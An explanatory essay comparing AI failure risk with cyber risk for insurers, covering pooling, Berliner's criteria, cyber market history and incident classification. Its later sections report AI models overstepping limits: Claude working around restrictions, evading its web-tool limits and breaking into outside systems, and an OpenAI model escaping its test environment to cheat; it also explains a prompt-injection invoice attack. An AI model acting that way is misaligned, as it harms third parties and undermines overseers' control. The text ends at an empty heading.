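# The 2026 study arguing that AI failure risk is harder to insure than cyber risk

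## What makes a risk insurable, and how cyber risk came to be insured

A November 2026 study in the journal *China Finance Review International* argued that AI failure risk is harder to insure because insurers cannot simply treat it like traditional cyber risk. AI failure risk is the chance of loss because an AI system gives a wrong output, takes a wrong action or stops working, with or without an attacker. Cyber risk is the chance of loss when computer systems or data are attacked or breached, or when they break down. Insurers have sold cyber insurance for more than two decades, and many in the industry expect AI insurance to develop the same way. Judging the study's claim requires knowing what conditions a risk must meet before insurers will cover it, and how far cyber risk has ever met them.

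### Pooling and the premium

An insurer collects a fixed payment, the premium, from many customers and pays the losses of the few who suffer one. Nobody can tell in advance which customers those will be. With enough of them, though, the insurer can tell fairly well what the total will come to, and it sets the premium accordingly:

premium = (frequency × severity) + expenses + a charge for uncertainty

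Frequency is how often a loss happens per policy per year, and severity is how much each loss costs. Their product is the expected loss. Actuaries call anything added to that in the premium a loading.

If 1,000 firms each have a 2% chance per year of losing $500,000, the expected loss per firm is 0.02 × $500,000, or $10,000. An insurer might add $3,000 for expenses and $2,000 for uncertainty, and charge each firm $15,000. A single firm will lose either nothing or $500,000 in a year, while an insurer covering all 1,000 expects 20 claims. If the losses are independent, with no shared cause, the number of claims will be between about 11 and 29 in roughly 19 years out of 20. With 100,000 such firms, it would usually stay within 5% of the expected 2,000, so pooling turns an unpredictable loss into a fairly predictable cost.

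The charge for uncertainty covers two risks. The first is bad luck, such as the year with 29 claims, and this part of the charge shrinks as the pool grows. The second is that the insurer's 2% estimate of claim frequency is wrong. If the true frequency is 4%, the expected loss per firm is $20,000, which is more than the whole premium, so each additional firm adds to the insurer's expected loss. An insurer with decades of claims data can keep this second part of the charge small, while one without it has to charge more or cover less.

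In the example, insurers spend two-thirds of the premium on claims. US cyber insurers have recently spent a smaller share. Their loss ratio (claims as a percentage of premium) was 53% in 2025, up from 48.7% the year before, according to figures from state insurance regulators reported in *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026).

Insurers pass on part of their risk by buying insurance of their own, called reinsurance, and cyber insurers rely on it heavily. Currat, Perry and Yong (2026), in *Cyber insurance unpacked*, a study for the Bank for International Settlements and the international body of insurance supervisors, report that insurers passed on between half and three-quarters of global cyber premiums in 2022–24. Five reinsurers accounted for 62% of cyber premiums in 2025. How much cyber risk an insurer can take on therefore depends a good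 deal on how much a few reinsurers will accept.

### Berliner's nine criteria

The standard checklist for judging whether a new kind of risk is insurable dates from 1982, when Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published *Limits of Insurability of Risks*. Insurers have used it for more than four decades, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, a 2025 report by Jia, Eling and Wang for the Geneva Association, the insurers' think tank, applies the same list to generative AI. Five of the nine criteria are actuarial and concern whether an insurer can price the risk, two concern the market, and two concern law and society.

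| Group | Criterion | What it requires | What failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuarial | Randomness of loss | Losses happen by chance, in a pattern that is roughly predictable | Past claims are a poor guide to future ones |
| Actuarial | Maximum possible loss | The worst single loss is one the insurer can bear | One event can ruin the insurer |
| Actuarial | Average loss amount | The insurer can estimate the size of a typical claim | The premium is guesswork |
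| Actuarial | Loss frequency | Similar losses happen often enough to count | The insurer cannot estimate the rate, and the pool does not even out |
| Actuarial | Information asymmetry | The buyer knows little about the risk that the insurer does not | Risky buyers crowd in, and buyers grow careless |
| Market | Adequate premiums | One price covers the insurer's costs and suits the buyer's budget | The insurer loses money, or nobody buys |
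| Market | Acceptable coverage limits | The most a policy will pay is enough to be worth having | The buyer still bears the losses that matter most |
| Societal | Consistency with public policy | Cover does not encourage harmful conduct | Governments and the public resist the product |
| Societal | Legal permissibility | The law allows the cover and is settled enough to write a contract around | The insurer cannot define or enforce what it sold |

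Unequal information causes two problems. The first is adverse selection, the tendency of riskier buyers to seek more insurance when the insurer cannot tell them apart from safer ones. Suppose that half of the 1,000 firms above have a 1% chance of loss and the other half 3%. The average is still 2%, so the insurer charges everyone $15,000. Safe firms have an expected loss of only $5,000 and find this a poor bargain. If they all leave, the insurer keeps 500 customers with an expected loss of $15,000 each. The premium then covers the expected claims but no expenses, so the insurer has to raise its price. In a real market, where risk varies by degrees from firm to firm, each increase can drive out the safest remaining customers. George Akerlof, Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz worked out the theory of such markets in the 1970s. Its main prediction, as CSIS summarises it, is that cover shrinks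 or disappears when insurers cannot verify what buyers know.

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care once a loss is insured. A firm with generous cyber cover may put off paying for proper backups. Insurers try to limit this by making the buyer bear the first part of any loss and by setting conditions for cover. Common conditions, according to Currat and colleagues, include multifactor authentication, sound backups and oversight of suppliers. But in interviews with the industry, they found that once a firm meets the minimum standard, improving its security further does little or nothing to improve its insurance terms.

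Jia and colleagues concede that grading a risk against the nine criteria is inherently subjective. The result depends as much on the contract as on the risk. A low limit on what the policy pays keeps the insurer's maximum loss bearable. An exclusion, wording that removes a stated kind of loss from cover, can cut out the part of a risk that nobody knows how to price. So "uninsurable" tends to mean uninsurable on terms that anyone would want to buy. Cyber insurance is a good example of how much insurers can do by adjusting the terms.

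### What a cyber policy pays for

Cyber policies still vary, but Currat and colleagues describe a common core. First-party cover pays for the buyer's own losses. After a data breach, it pays for forensic investigators, notices to the people whose data leaked, public relations and credit monitoring. If criminals lock the firm's files with ransomware and demand money to unlock them, it pays for the response and often for the ransom. It also includes business interruption cover, which replaces income lost while systems are down, and pays to restore or replace damaged data. Third-party cover pays for claims that others bring against the buyer over a security failure or privacy breach, including legal costs, and for regulators' fines where the law allows it.

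Ransomware is the most expensive kind of cyber loss. The insurer Coalition said its average ransomware loss in 2025 was $269,000 per claim. CIR Magazine's *Insurance covers majority of cyber breach losses* describes a study of 5,500 claims in which the broker Willis put the average at £3.9 million and the average incident at 25 days. The two loss figures differ more than tenfold, presumably because the companies serve firms of very different sizes. Average severity therefore depends on whose customers are in the sample, even for ransomware, the best-documented kind of cyber loss.

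The trigger is the event that must happen before a policy pays. In cyber insurance it is usually an incident that compromises a computer system or the data on it. The cause is typically an attack, but policies commonly cover system malfunctions and human error too, and non-malicious incidents made up a third of the large cyber claims at the insurer Allianz in 2024. Currat and colleagues use fraud to illustrate the limit of this trigger. If a swindler persuades an employee to wire money without accessing the company's network, the loss may fall under a crime policy, but the cyber policy may pay if the fraud leads to an intrusion or a data breach.

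Insurers deliberately limit what the standard cyber policy covers. They commonly exclude war and hostile acts by states, and failures of infrastructure such as power grids and undersea cables. They generally leave bodily injury and physical damage to other kinds of insurance. Cover for income lost when a supplier's systems go down is not standard either, and often applies only to suppliers named in the policy.

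### How insurers learned to cover it

By Berliner's standards, cyber risk looked hard to insure. Victims kept quiet to protect their reputations, so insurers had little data on losses, and the data they had went out of date as attackers changed their methods. The American Academy of Actuaries observed in 2021 that cyber insurers had historically lacked the in-house data that insurers in most other property and casualty lines take for granted. Insurers had been selling cyber insurance for many years by 2022, but in a survey of central banks that the Bank for International Settlements published that year, the vast majority of respondents thought insurance markets were still too immature to price and cover the losses from a cyber attack effectively.

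CSIS estimates that the cyber insurance market took roughly 20 years to mature. In its account, insurers began by writing narrow cyber exclusions into their policies in the late 1990s, and a separate specialty market followed in the 2010s. Currat and colleagues write that North American firms bought cyber cover partly because of early data-breach laws and partly because insurers had tightened their ordinary commercial policies to exclude the cost of responding to a breach. Insurers were reluctant at first to offer high limits, and Jia and colleagues expect the same with generative AI.

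Meanwhile, many policies written without cyber risk in mind could still cover it. A property policy that covered all damage except what it listed might not mention cyber attacks at all. Insurers call this silent cyber. In 2017, destructive malware called NotPetya spread through companies around the world, and some property insurers had to pay for a risk they had never assessed or charged for. About 85% of the insured losses came from claims on property policies that neither included nor excluded cyber attacks, according to a Swiss Re figure that Currat and colleagues cite.

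Insurers reduced silent cyber cover largely by changing the wording of their policies. In 2019 Lloyd's of London, the insurance marketplace, ordered its members to state in every policy whether it covered or excluded cyber losses. The London market also drew up two model clauses, LMA 5400 and LMA 5401, for removing cyber risk from property policies, and insurers then created new products to cover what the clauses removed. In the 2022 stress test by Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, silent cover accounted for around 7% of insurers' gross losses in each of three hypothetical cyber disasters, a significant fall from the 2019 test. But half of Bermuda's insurance groups still had some silent cyber exposure when the island's regulator reported on it in 2025. The newer exclusions for state-backed attacks may not yet have been tested in court.

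Ransomware claims jumped during the Covid-19 pandemic, and insurers raised premiums steeply, lowered their limits for ransomware and demanded better security. Prices have since fallen. Hinton reports that US cyber rates fell in the first quarter of 2026 for the eighth quarter in a row, even as the number of claims rose.

Eling, Jia and Wang, in *Insights*, a short article for actuaries, credit the maturing of cyber insurance to iterative learning and cooperation, and expect AI to follow a similar path. Claims data gives this view some support. US domestic insurers reported 56,323 cyber claims in 2025, more than six times as many as in 2017, so they now have evidence that nobody had when the market began. CSIS is less positive, arguing that insurers learned to price cyber risk without ever building the means to verify how well their customers controlled it. Data also remained a problem after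 the early years. Currat and colleagues cannot say whether limited data makes cyber cover too cheap or too expensive, since some observers think cautious insurers overestimate the risk and others point out that no truly systemic event has yet tested the prices. Cyber risk never met all nine criteria, but insurers found terms on which they could sell cover anyway, so a poor score for AI on the same checklist is not enough to show that AI failures are uninsurable.

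### How much cyber loss insurers carry

The cyber insurance market is still small. Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* projects worldwide premiums of $16.4 billion for 2026 and $17.1 billion for 2027, growth of about 4%. Munich Re's *Global Cyber Risk and Insurance Survey 2026* forecasts much faster growth, from nearly $15 billion in 2025 to around $28 billion by 2030, or about 13% a year. The United States accounted for about $9.46 billion of premiums in 2025.

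However, the Global Federation of Insurance Associations estimated in 2023 that insurance covers only about 1% of the world's economic losses from cyber incidents, a figure that Currat and colleagues repeat. Estimates of total yearly losses run from about $1 trillion to more than $10 trillion, so even if insurers paid out all of a $15 billion premium income, they would cover 1.5% of the lowest estimate. The estimate of total losses is the weak point because it includes items that are hard to measure, such as damage to reputations, so "around 99% uninsured" is reliable only as an order of magnitude.

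The Willis study found that insurance covered more than 95% of the average data breach loss and 90% of the average first-party loss, but it looked at claims, which only insured firms can make. For those firms, payment seems fairly dependable. The Geneva Association cites a global study in which 92% of the potentially covered losses reported to insurers were in fact covered, about the same as the share of motor claims that British insurers pay.

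Most of the gap comes from firms with too little cover or none. Swiss Re estimates that 60–70% of large companies buy cyber insurance, compared with 10–20% of small and medium-sized ones and 5–10% of the very smallest. Insurers want to sell these firms more cover, and prices are falling because supply exceeds demand. In a 2024 Munich Re survey, a third of businesses without cover cited the price, and about a quarter had not known that such insurance existed.

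For the largest losses, the amount of cover insurers will offer is a tighter constraint. Large American companies buy limits averaging about $120 million, and over the past five years about ten losses a year would have exceeded that. The cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost an estimated $2.5 billion. One source told Currat and colleagues that the limit available to a large company might be around $750 million, though they treat this figure as anecdotal.

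## The study in China Finance Review International and what it argues

The study argues that insurers cannot simply treat AI failure risk like cyber risk, and that AI failure risk is therefore harder to insure. The second claim does not follow from the first without further reasons. Fire also differs from cyber risk, yet insurers find it much easier to cover. A difference makes a risk harder to insure only if it removes something insurers depend on, such as a clear trigger or a record of past claims.

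Whether AI failures are harder to insure than cyber attacks also depends on the date used for comparison. Insurers might find AI failures much harder to cover than cyber attacks are today, but no harder than cyber attacks were in 2000. Even if AI failures are harder to insure, insurers could reuse parts of cyber insurance, such as its security conditions or its way of capping payouts, and still need a new trigger and new prices.

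The journal had called for papers for a special issue, "Cyber Risks in the Era of AI", edited by Kwangmin Jung and Linfeng Zhang, with submissions due by May 2026. The study would suit that issue, but its inclusion is unconfirmed.

### The argument in steps

The table sets out a fuller version of the argument, but only steps 6 and 7 are the study's own claims. The four reasons at the start are common in other work on AI insurance, and step 5 is an assumption the argument needs to reach its conclusion.

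| Step | Statement | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An AI system can cause a loss without any security breach | Other work on AI insurance |
| 2 | Insurers have few recorded AI losses from which to set a price | Other work on AI insurance |
| 3 | One fault can cause losses for many policyholders at once | Other work on AI insurance |
| 4 | After a loss, it is hard to establish what caused it and who was at fault | Other work on AI insurance |
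| 5 | Insurers' methods for cyber risk work only where these problems are absent or milder | Assumption |
| 6 | So insurers cannot simply treat AI failure risk like cyber risk | The study |
| 7 | So AI failure risk is harder to insure | The study |

*What AI Means for Insurance Risk*, from CyberCube, which analyses cyber risk for insurers, makes the point about breaches. It notes that an AI system can do harm through a hallucination (a false output presented as fact) while working as designed and with no attacker involved. A cyber policy usually pays when something compromises a system, and often when a system malfunctions, but here neither has happened. On its own, this is a problem of contract wording, because an insurer could write a policy that pays when an AI output is wrong. Steps 2 to 4 have to show why that policy would be hard to price or honour.

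CyberCube also sees similarities between the two risks, including single points of failure, human error, and threats that become faster and cheaper as AI improves. It still concludes that AI risk needs its own framework. The company has built such a framework, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

Loss records are thin partly because AI products are new, and that will change with time. But past losses may also be a poor guide to future ones. Eling and colleagues rate the predictability of losses from generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) as low, because losses can come from unique interactions that nobody foresaw. If they are right, ten more years of claims would help AI insurers less than ten years of claims helped cyber insurers.

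Simultaneous losses would be a problem even for an insurer with perfect data. Suppose the 1,000 firms in the earlier example, each with a 2% yearly chance of losing $500,000, all rely on the same AI model, and the 2% chance comes entirely from a fault that hits all of them at once. The expected loss per firm is still $10,000, but instead of about 20 claims a year, the insurer gets no claims in 49 years out of 50 and 1,000 claims in the other. In that year it owes $500 million against $15 million in premiums. The University of St.Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026) presents a separate report, written with Zurich Insurance Group, on how seemingly independent AI systems can share weaknesses. Failures could then spread across many businesses and whole industries.

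Insurers also have fewer recorded AI losses because causes are hard to establish, and they cannot count losses they do not recognise as AI-related. Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, reports that businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk in Allianz's figures, yet it does not make the top 20 in claims data. Allianz attributes the gap to labelling. Many AI losses are recorded under cyber, product liability or directors' and officers' insurance, which covers claims against a company's managers, and most insurers are not yet equipped to track AI's part in them. Employees also use public AI tools without approval, so the firm may not know that AI played a part. Michael Daum, who leads Allianz's AI claims centre, calls the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg".

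That may be right, but the claims data cannot confirm it. The count would be low whether insurers were missing most AI losses or AI rarely caused losses large enough to claim for. A ranking of what businesses worry about cannot confirm it either, since people can worry about a risk long before it costs them anything.

The assumption in step 5 is the weakest part of the argument. Cyber insurers also started with little data, and NotPetya struck many companies at once. AI failure differs from cyber risk in degree on both points, and how much depends on whether it is compared with cyber insurance now or in its early years. Losses without a breach or a malfunction look more like a difference in kind, but they are the easiest of the four problems to fix by rewriting the policy. The study's claim is therefore stronger if the problems make each other worse. For example, a new trigger is easy to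 write but hard to price when few insurers have recorded the losses that would set it off.

### Three meanings of "harder to insure"

AI cover could be more expensive than cyber cover, narrower, or unavailable. The same example, with a $15,000 premium that includes $10,000 for expected claims and $2,000 for uncertainty, shows how these outcomes differ.

Cover becomes more expensive if the insurer offers the same policy but charges more for uncertainty. If it raises that charge to $7,000 because it does not trust its estimate of how often losses happen, the premium rises to $20,000 for the same $500,000 of protection. Limited loss data leads most directly to this result, and better data would lower the price.

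Narrower cover means that the policy pays for less at the same price. If the insurer kept the premium at $15,000 but halved the most it would pay, to $250,000, expected claims would fall to $5,000 per firm. If losses then turned out to be twice as frequent as the insurer expected, expected claims would rise to $10,000, still less than the premium. The lower limit protects the insurer from underestimating how often losses occur, but leaves each firm that suffers a loss $250,000 short. An exclusion has a similar effect, but removes a whole kind of loss instead of part of every loss. Insurers are likely to prefer these measures when they fear simultaneous claims, because a higher price does little to help in a year with $500 million in claims.

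Cover is unavailable when no price suits both the insurer and the buyer. For example, an insurer that needs $20,000 will not sell to a firm that will pay at most $18,000. Higher prices can therefore make cover unavailable to some buyers while others keep buying it. Narrower cover can also be effectively unavailable if the policy no longer pays for the losses the buyer wanted to insure against.

Insurers already sell policies for some AI failures, including poor model performance and hallucinations, so it is false to say that cover for AI failures is "not available at all". The study's claim that AI failure risk is harder to insure than cyber risk does not depend on that. It is correct if AI cover is more expensive or narrower than cyber cover for a comparable loss, but this is difficult to check. Comparing prices is of little use unless the limits, exclusions and buyers are also similar,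 because an AI policy may be cheap only because it covers very little.

### The Geneva Association's ratings

Jia and colleagues' ratings of generative AI for the Geneva Association partly support the study. They found problems under several of Berliner's criteria and single out the maximum possible loss, which they consider excessive. In their article for actuaries, they add that they expect the average loss per incident to be significant, and that the potential severity of some losses, such as those from misinformation campaigns or regulators' fines, makes pricing even harder. The same three researchers wrote the report and the article, so the two count as one expert judgement.

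Policy limits only partly solve the problem of maximum loss, because an insurer cannot easily cap its total loss across thousands of policies without selling fewer or buying more reinsurance. A poor rating for maximum loss therefore matters most if AI failures can hit many policyholders at once.

The report and the journal study both conclude that AI is hard to insure, but their claims differ slightly. Cyber risk does not meet all of Berliner's criteria either, so a poor score for generative AI does not show that generative AI is harder to insure. The ratings also cover only generative AI, while AI failure risk includes failures of other systems, such as one that wrongly rejects loan applications or misreads a medical scan. Those systems may have steadier error rates that are easier to measure.

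The same researchers expect AI insurance to mature much as cyber insurance did, which is compatible with the study's claim. Insurers could learn about AI as gradually as they learned about cyber risk and still be unable to use cyber policy wording or prices in the meantime. Any disagreement would be over how long the learning takes and whether it ever produces reliable prices.

### What buyers say they want

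The Geneva Association's researchers also surveyed 600 corporate insurance decision-makers in the United States, China, Britain, Japan, Germany and France. More than 90% believed their business needed insurance against AI-related risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. Demand was strongest among medium-sized and large firms, and in technology and finance. Respondents in the United States and China, the two countries furthest ahead in adopting generative AI, were the most interested. Those in Japan, Germany and France were more cautious, and those in Britain were in between.

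Respondents worried more about direct financial and legal risks than about damage to their reputation. This helps insurers, who can measure legal costs far more easily than reputational harm.

Firms that used generative AI heavily, or had already had a serious incident with it, tended to be more interested in cover. The researchers see a hint of adverse selection in this, but heavy users also have more to insure, just as a company with a large fleet buys more motor insurance. An insurer can guard against adverse selection by asking how much AI a firm uses and what has gone wrong before, though the firm may not know the answer if employees use AI without approval.

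The figures are stronger evidence that firms are interested than that they will buy. People asked a hypothetical question about price tend to name more than they would pay. Firms also don't always buy insurance they need, and most small and medium-sized companies still do not buy cyber insurance. Although these respondents handle insurance for a living, many felt ill-equipped to judge their exposure to generative AI or the cover they needed, and without knowing what they could lose, they cannot say with much confidence what protection is worth. The Geneva Association's members are insurers, so they also have an interest in finding demand.

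Sampling error matters less for the overall results. With 600 randomly chosen respondents, a figure of two-thirds would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. If the sample was split evenly between the countries, each would have about 100 respondents and a margin of up to ten points, so small differences between countries such as Germany and France could easily be due to chance.

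It is also unclear how much cover an extra 10% would buy. On the example's $15,000 premium, it adds $1,500. If two-thirds of that goes to claims, as with the rest of the premium, it covers $1,000 of expected loss, enough for a one-in-500 annual chance of a $500,000 AI failure. If such failures were as common as the firm's other losses, at one in 50, the insurer would have to double the premium. Some respondents may be willing to pay that, since 10% was only the minimum they accepted, but the share who accepted at least 10% does not show how many.

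## How an AI failure differs from a cyber incident

An AI failure occurs when an AI system produces a false output, takes an action its owner would not have wanted, or stops working. Cyber incidents include attacks, breaches and breakdowns, so the two categories overlap. A crashed AI service is both an AI failure and a cyber incident, and so is an attack that makes an AI system misbehave.

The study's claim depends partly on how much of AI failure falls outside that overlap. Three questions help classify a loss: whether there was an attacker, whether anyone or anything got past a system's security, and whether the AI system worked as designed. An AI system works as designed if it runs the way its developers built it to, even if it produces something its owner never intended.

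### Wrong answers with no attacker

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares before flying to his grandmother's funeral. The chatbot told him he could buy an ordinary ticket and apply for the reduced fare after the trip. The law firm DWW notes that it also linked to a page on the airline's site that contradicted this. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia awarded him $650.88 in damages, according to Thompson's *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (2024).

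The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a summary by another law firm, McCarthy Tétrault, quotes the tribunal's finding that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Air Canada had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or from a chatbot.

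The Air Canada case involved no attacker and no breach. The airline gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used, so it is unclear whether the chatbot worked as designed. ChatGPT came out only at the end of that November, so this may have been an older, scripted program. If so, its wrong answer was close to an ordinary website mistake. The ruling is good evidence that a company can be liable for what its chatbot tells people, but weaker evidence about how modern AI fails.

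A clearer case is that of the consulting firm Deloitte, whose Australian business partly refunded the government in 2025 for a report costing about A$440,000, after OpenAI's model GPT-4o had invented citations, experts and a legal quotation. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum use the case in *Machine State of Mind*, CyberCube's full report on AI risk, as an example of bad information that a person then acts on. Language models generate text that plausibly continues what came before, and an invented reference can look as plausible as a real one, so the software can produce one without malfunctioning.

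### Deepfakes and hidden instructions

A finance employee at the engineering firm Arup received a message that appeared to come from the chief financial officer, and suspected a scam. The employee then joined a video call with what looked like about a dozen familiar colleagues, all of them deepfakes (AI-generated imitations), and afterwards authorised 15 transfers totalling about $25.6 million. The AI worked as the criminals intended. According to Laux and colleagues, the criminals used publicly available footage and did not break into Arup's network.

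This was a fraud with a more convincing disguise, not strictly an AI failure or a breach. It is grouped with cyber incidents only because insurers generally handle such losses under cyber and crime policies. Even then, the victim may not be paid. GARP (2025), a risk managers' association, published a warning that many policies do not cover fraudulent transfers.

Hidden instructions are harder to classify as either an AI failure or a cyber incident. Suppose a firm processes invoices with an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. A criminal sends an invoice containing an instruction to change a supplier's bank details, written in text too faint for a person to notice. The agent follows the instruction, and the next payment goes to the criminal. This attack, called prompt injection, works because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the contents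 of a document as the same kind of input and cannot reliably tell them apart.

There is plainly an attacker, but it is unclear whether there is a breach, because the criminal never logged in to anything and the agent used access that the firm had given it. The closest human equivalent is an employee whom a swindler talks into wiring money. Laux and colleagues classify this kind of attack in two ways. They list prompt injection among the attack methods that cyber and crime policies generally still cover, but they also list agent hijacking, and actions taken on bad instructions, among the cases where AI no longer fits the cyber model.

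### Outages, bugs and withdrawals

On 23 February 2026 several Claude products, including the service through which other companies' software uses the models, produced an unusual number of errors for just under two hours. Anthropic, which makes Claude, posted updates in *Elevated errors on Claude Haiku 4.5* (2026) but did not state a cause. The disruption meets both definitions, but it raises few new questions for a cyber insurer. Many firms build products on a foundation model, which is a large general-purpose model, and Laux and colleagues describe an outage at its provider as a new version of a familiar cyber exposure.

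Less visible faults are harder to classify. Willison (2025), a software developer, reproduces a notice from Anthropic about a bug that affected the quality of some Claude answers between 26 August and 5 September 2025. The service stayed up, and a customer who got a bad answer could not easily have known whether it came from the bug or was an ordinary model mistake. A cyber policy that covers malfunctions might pay in the first case and not in the second, although the answer could be the same.

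Customers can also lose access to an AI system without an attack, a breach or a malfunction. Laux and colleagues recount how Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in June 2026, withdrew it three days later under pressure from the US government, and restored it on 1 July.

### Claude's actions on real websites

On 18 July 2026, in a test at Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On one page, part of a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a form indicating that it might have information about a case. The police did not know about this until Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Nobody had attacked anything, and the form was open to the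 public, so this was a pure AI failure, though it apparently caused no financial loss.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes three other kinds of behaviour:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. That is a breach with no human attacker.
- Claude got at data that required an access token or a fee. In one case it queried a state agency's database without paying, and it is debatable whether that breached the agency's security.
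- Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits on its own web tool. The restriction it evaded was Anthropic's.

Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. The company says the real-world impact was minimal. It has switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring works. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic did not publish how many incidents there were or in what share of test runs they occurred, so an insurer could not estimate their frequency from what it published.

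Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more serious incidents that came to light earlier, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security exercises. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, a rate of roughly one in 47,000. That rate is a poor guide to ordinary use because the exercises called for hacking and the models ran without the security safeguards of released versions.

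An AI-written entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), attributes the access to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. But the misconfiguration was only part of the cause. In a follow-up test, Anthropic altered a transcript to give Claude Mythos 5 stronger signs that it was on real systems. The model kept attacking, even though it acknowledged that real harm was more likely.

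| Case | Attacker? | Security breached? | AI worked as designed? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot | No | No | Unknown | Pure AI failure |
| Deloitte's invented citations | No | No | Yes | Pure AI failure |
| Claude's false police tip | No | No | Yes, but with an unwanted result | Pure AI failure |
| Arup deepfake | Yes | None reported | Yes, for the criminals | Fraud, closest to cyber |
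| Hidden instructions in an invoice | Yes | Debatable | Yes, but it obeyed the wrong person | Mixed |
| Claude's break-ins during exercises | No human attacker | Yes | Debatable | Mixed |
| Provider outage, February 2026 | None reported | None reported | No | Mixed, but familiar to cyber insurers |

In a purely cyber case, AI either plays no part or works as the attacker intends, so the table contains none. An example is JadePuffer, a ransomware operation of July 2026 that Laux and colleagues call the first on record run by an AI agent from start to finish. For the victim, it was an ordinary ransomware attack in which the agent stole login details, encrypted the company's database and demanded payment in bitcoin.

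### Why mixed cases matter most for a claim

Mixed cases leave the most room for dispute, though they may not be the most common. A firm clearly has a cyber claim when criminals encrypt its files, and a complaint about a consultant's invented citations is clearly about the quality of the work. But if a criminal misleads the invoice agent into sending $500,000, the firm can say that someone compromised its system, while the insurer can reply that the agent ran normally and used access it already had. Both descriptions are accurate, so payment depends on whether the policy counts misleading an agent as compromising a system. Wording from before such agents existed is unlikely to settle that.

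The same event can also look different to two policyholders. In July 2026 an OpenAI model under test found previously unknown software bugs, escaped its offline environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal information for cheating on the test. This was a cyberattack for Hugging Face, but for OpenAI it was an AI failure with no criminal to blame. If both companies had been insured, Hugging Face's insurer would have been dealing with a breach, and OpenAI's insurer with the company's liability for its own software.

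A single incident can cause both deliberate and unintended damage. *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map* (Hinton, 2026) describes an intrusion at an Australian energy utility in which an AI system helping the attacker knocked a firewall offline. The attacker wanted access, and nobody had told the AI to cause an outage.

Laux and colleagues conclude from such cases that AI blurs the distinction between malicious and accidental acts, which they consider important in cyber policy definitions. They are right, but the blurring matters less under the many policies that cover human error and malfunctions as well as attacks. Under those policies, the insurer can accept that a breach occurred without deciding whether the agent intended it. Losses that involve neither a breach nor a malfunction, such as Deloitte's, are harder cases because calling them accidental does not bring them within the policy.

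### CyberCube's framework

CyberCube published its framework in September 2026. Laux and colleagues start from the company's model of a cyber catastrophe, which has four parts: an attacker, the attacker's methods, a technology on which many firms depend, and the resulting losses. They find that AI fits this model when it is a method of attack or a shared technology, but not when it is itself the actor or when it causes losses that only a person could have caused before, such as those from professional malpractice.

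CyberCube therefore sorts AI risk along four dimensions. "Information" covers legal exposure from a model's design, "intelligence" covers bad outputs and decisions, "tactics" covers the use of AI as a tool for harm, and "technology stack" covers AI as a single point of failure. The dimensions contain six "event families". The last column of the table applies the definition of AI failure given above and is not part of CyberCube's framework.

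| Event family | Dimension | Example | CyberCube's view | AI failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media, regulatory and protected information | Information | Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books used in training | New to AI | No, the AI makes no error while running |
| Output generation failure | Intelligence | Deloitte's invented citations | New to AI | Yes |
| Automated decision failure | Intelligence | Air Canada's chatbot | New to AI | Yes |
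| AI physical perils | Intelligence and tactics | A $243 million award over a fatal crash involving Tesla's driver-assistance system | Both new to AI and an effect on cyber and crime | Yes, except when people use AI to cause harm on purpose |
| Adversarial exploitation | Tactics | Arup deepfake | An effect on cyber and crime | Only when someone makes an AI system misbehave |
| Supply chain and dependency failure | Technology stack | The withdrawal of Fable 5 | An effect on cyber and crime | Usually |

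CyberCube's "AI risk" therefore covers more than AI failure risk. The $1.5 billion settlement is by far the largest sum among its examples, but the dispute was about how Anthropic obtained books, so it isn't evidence of whether insurers can cover an AI system that makes mistakes. The families most relevant to the study's claim are bad outputs, bad decisions and physical harm.

The categories are also hard to apply consistently. Laux and colleagues separate outputs from decisions by whether the AI had the autonomy to act or only gave information to a person, who chose what to do with it. They classify the Air Canada case as a decision. But the chatbot only gave Moffatt information, and he chose to buy the ticket, so by their test the case belongs under outputs. If insurers used the categories to count claims, they would have to agree on how to classify such cases, or their figures would not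 be comparable.

CyberCube sells risk models to insurers, so its argument needs checking against cases. The central point holds in Deloitte's case, where the loss happened with no attacker and no breach. The framework does not estimate how often losses in each family occur or what they usually cost. Laux and colleagues also do not say which policies should pay. They leave their grid of the six families against eleven types of policy blank for insurers to fill in.

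### Old risks from a new source

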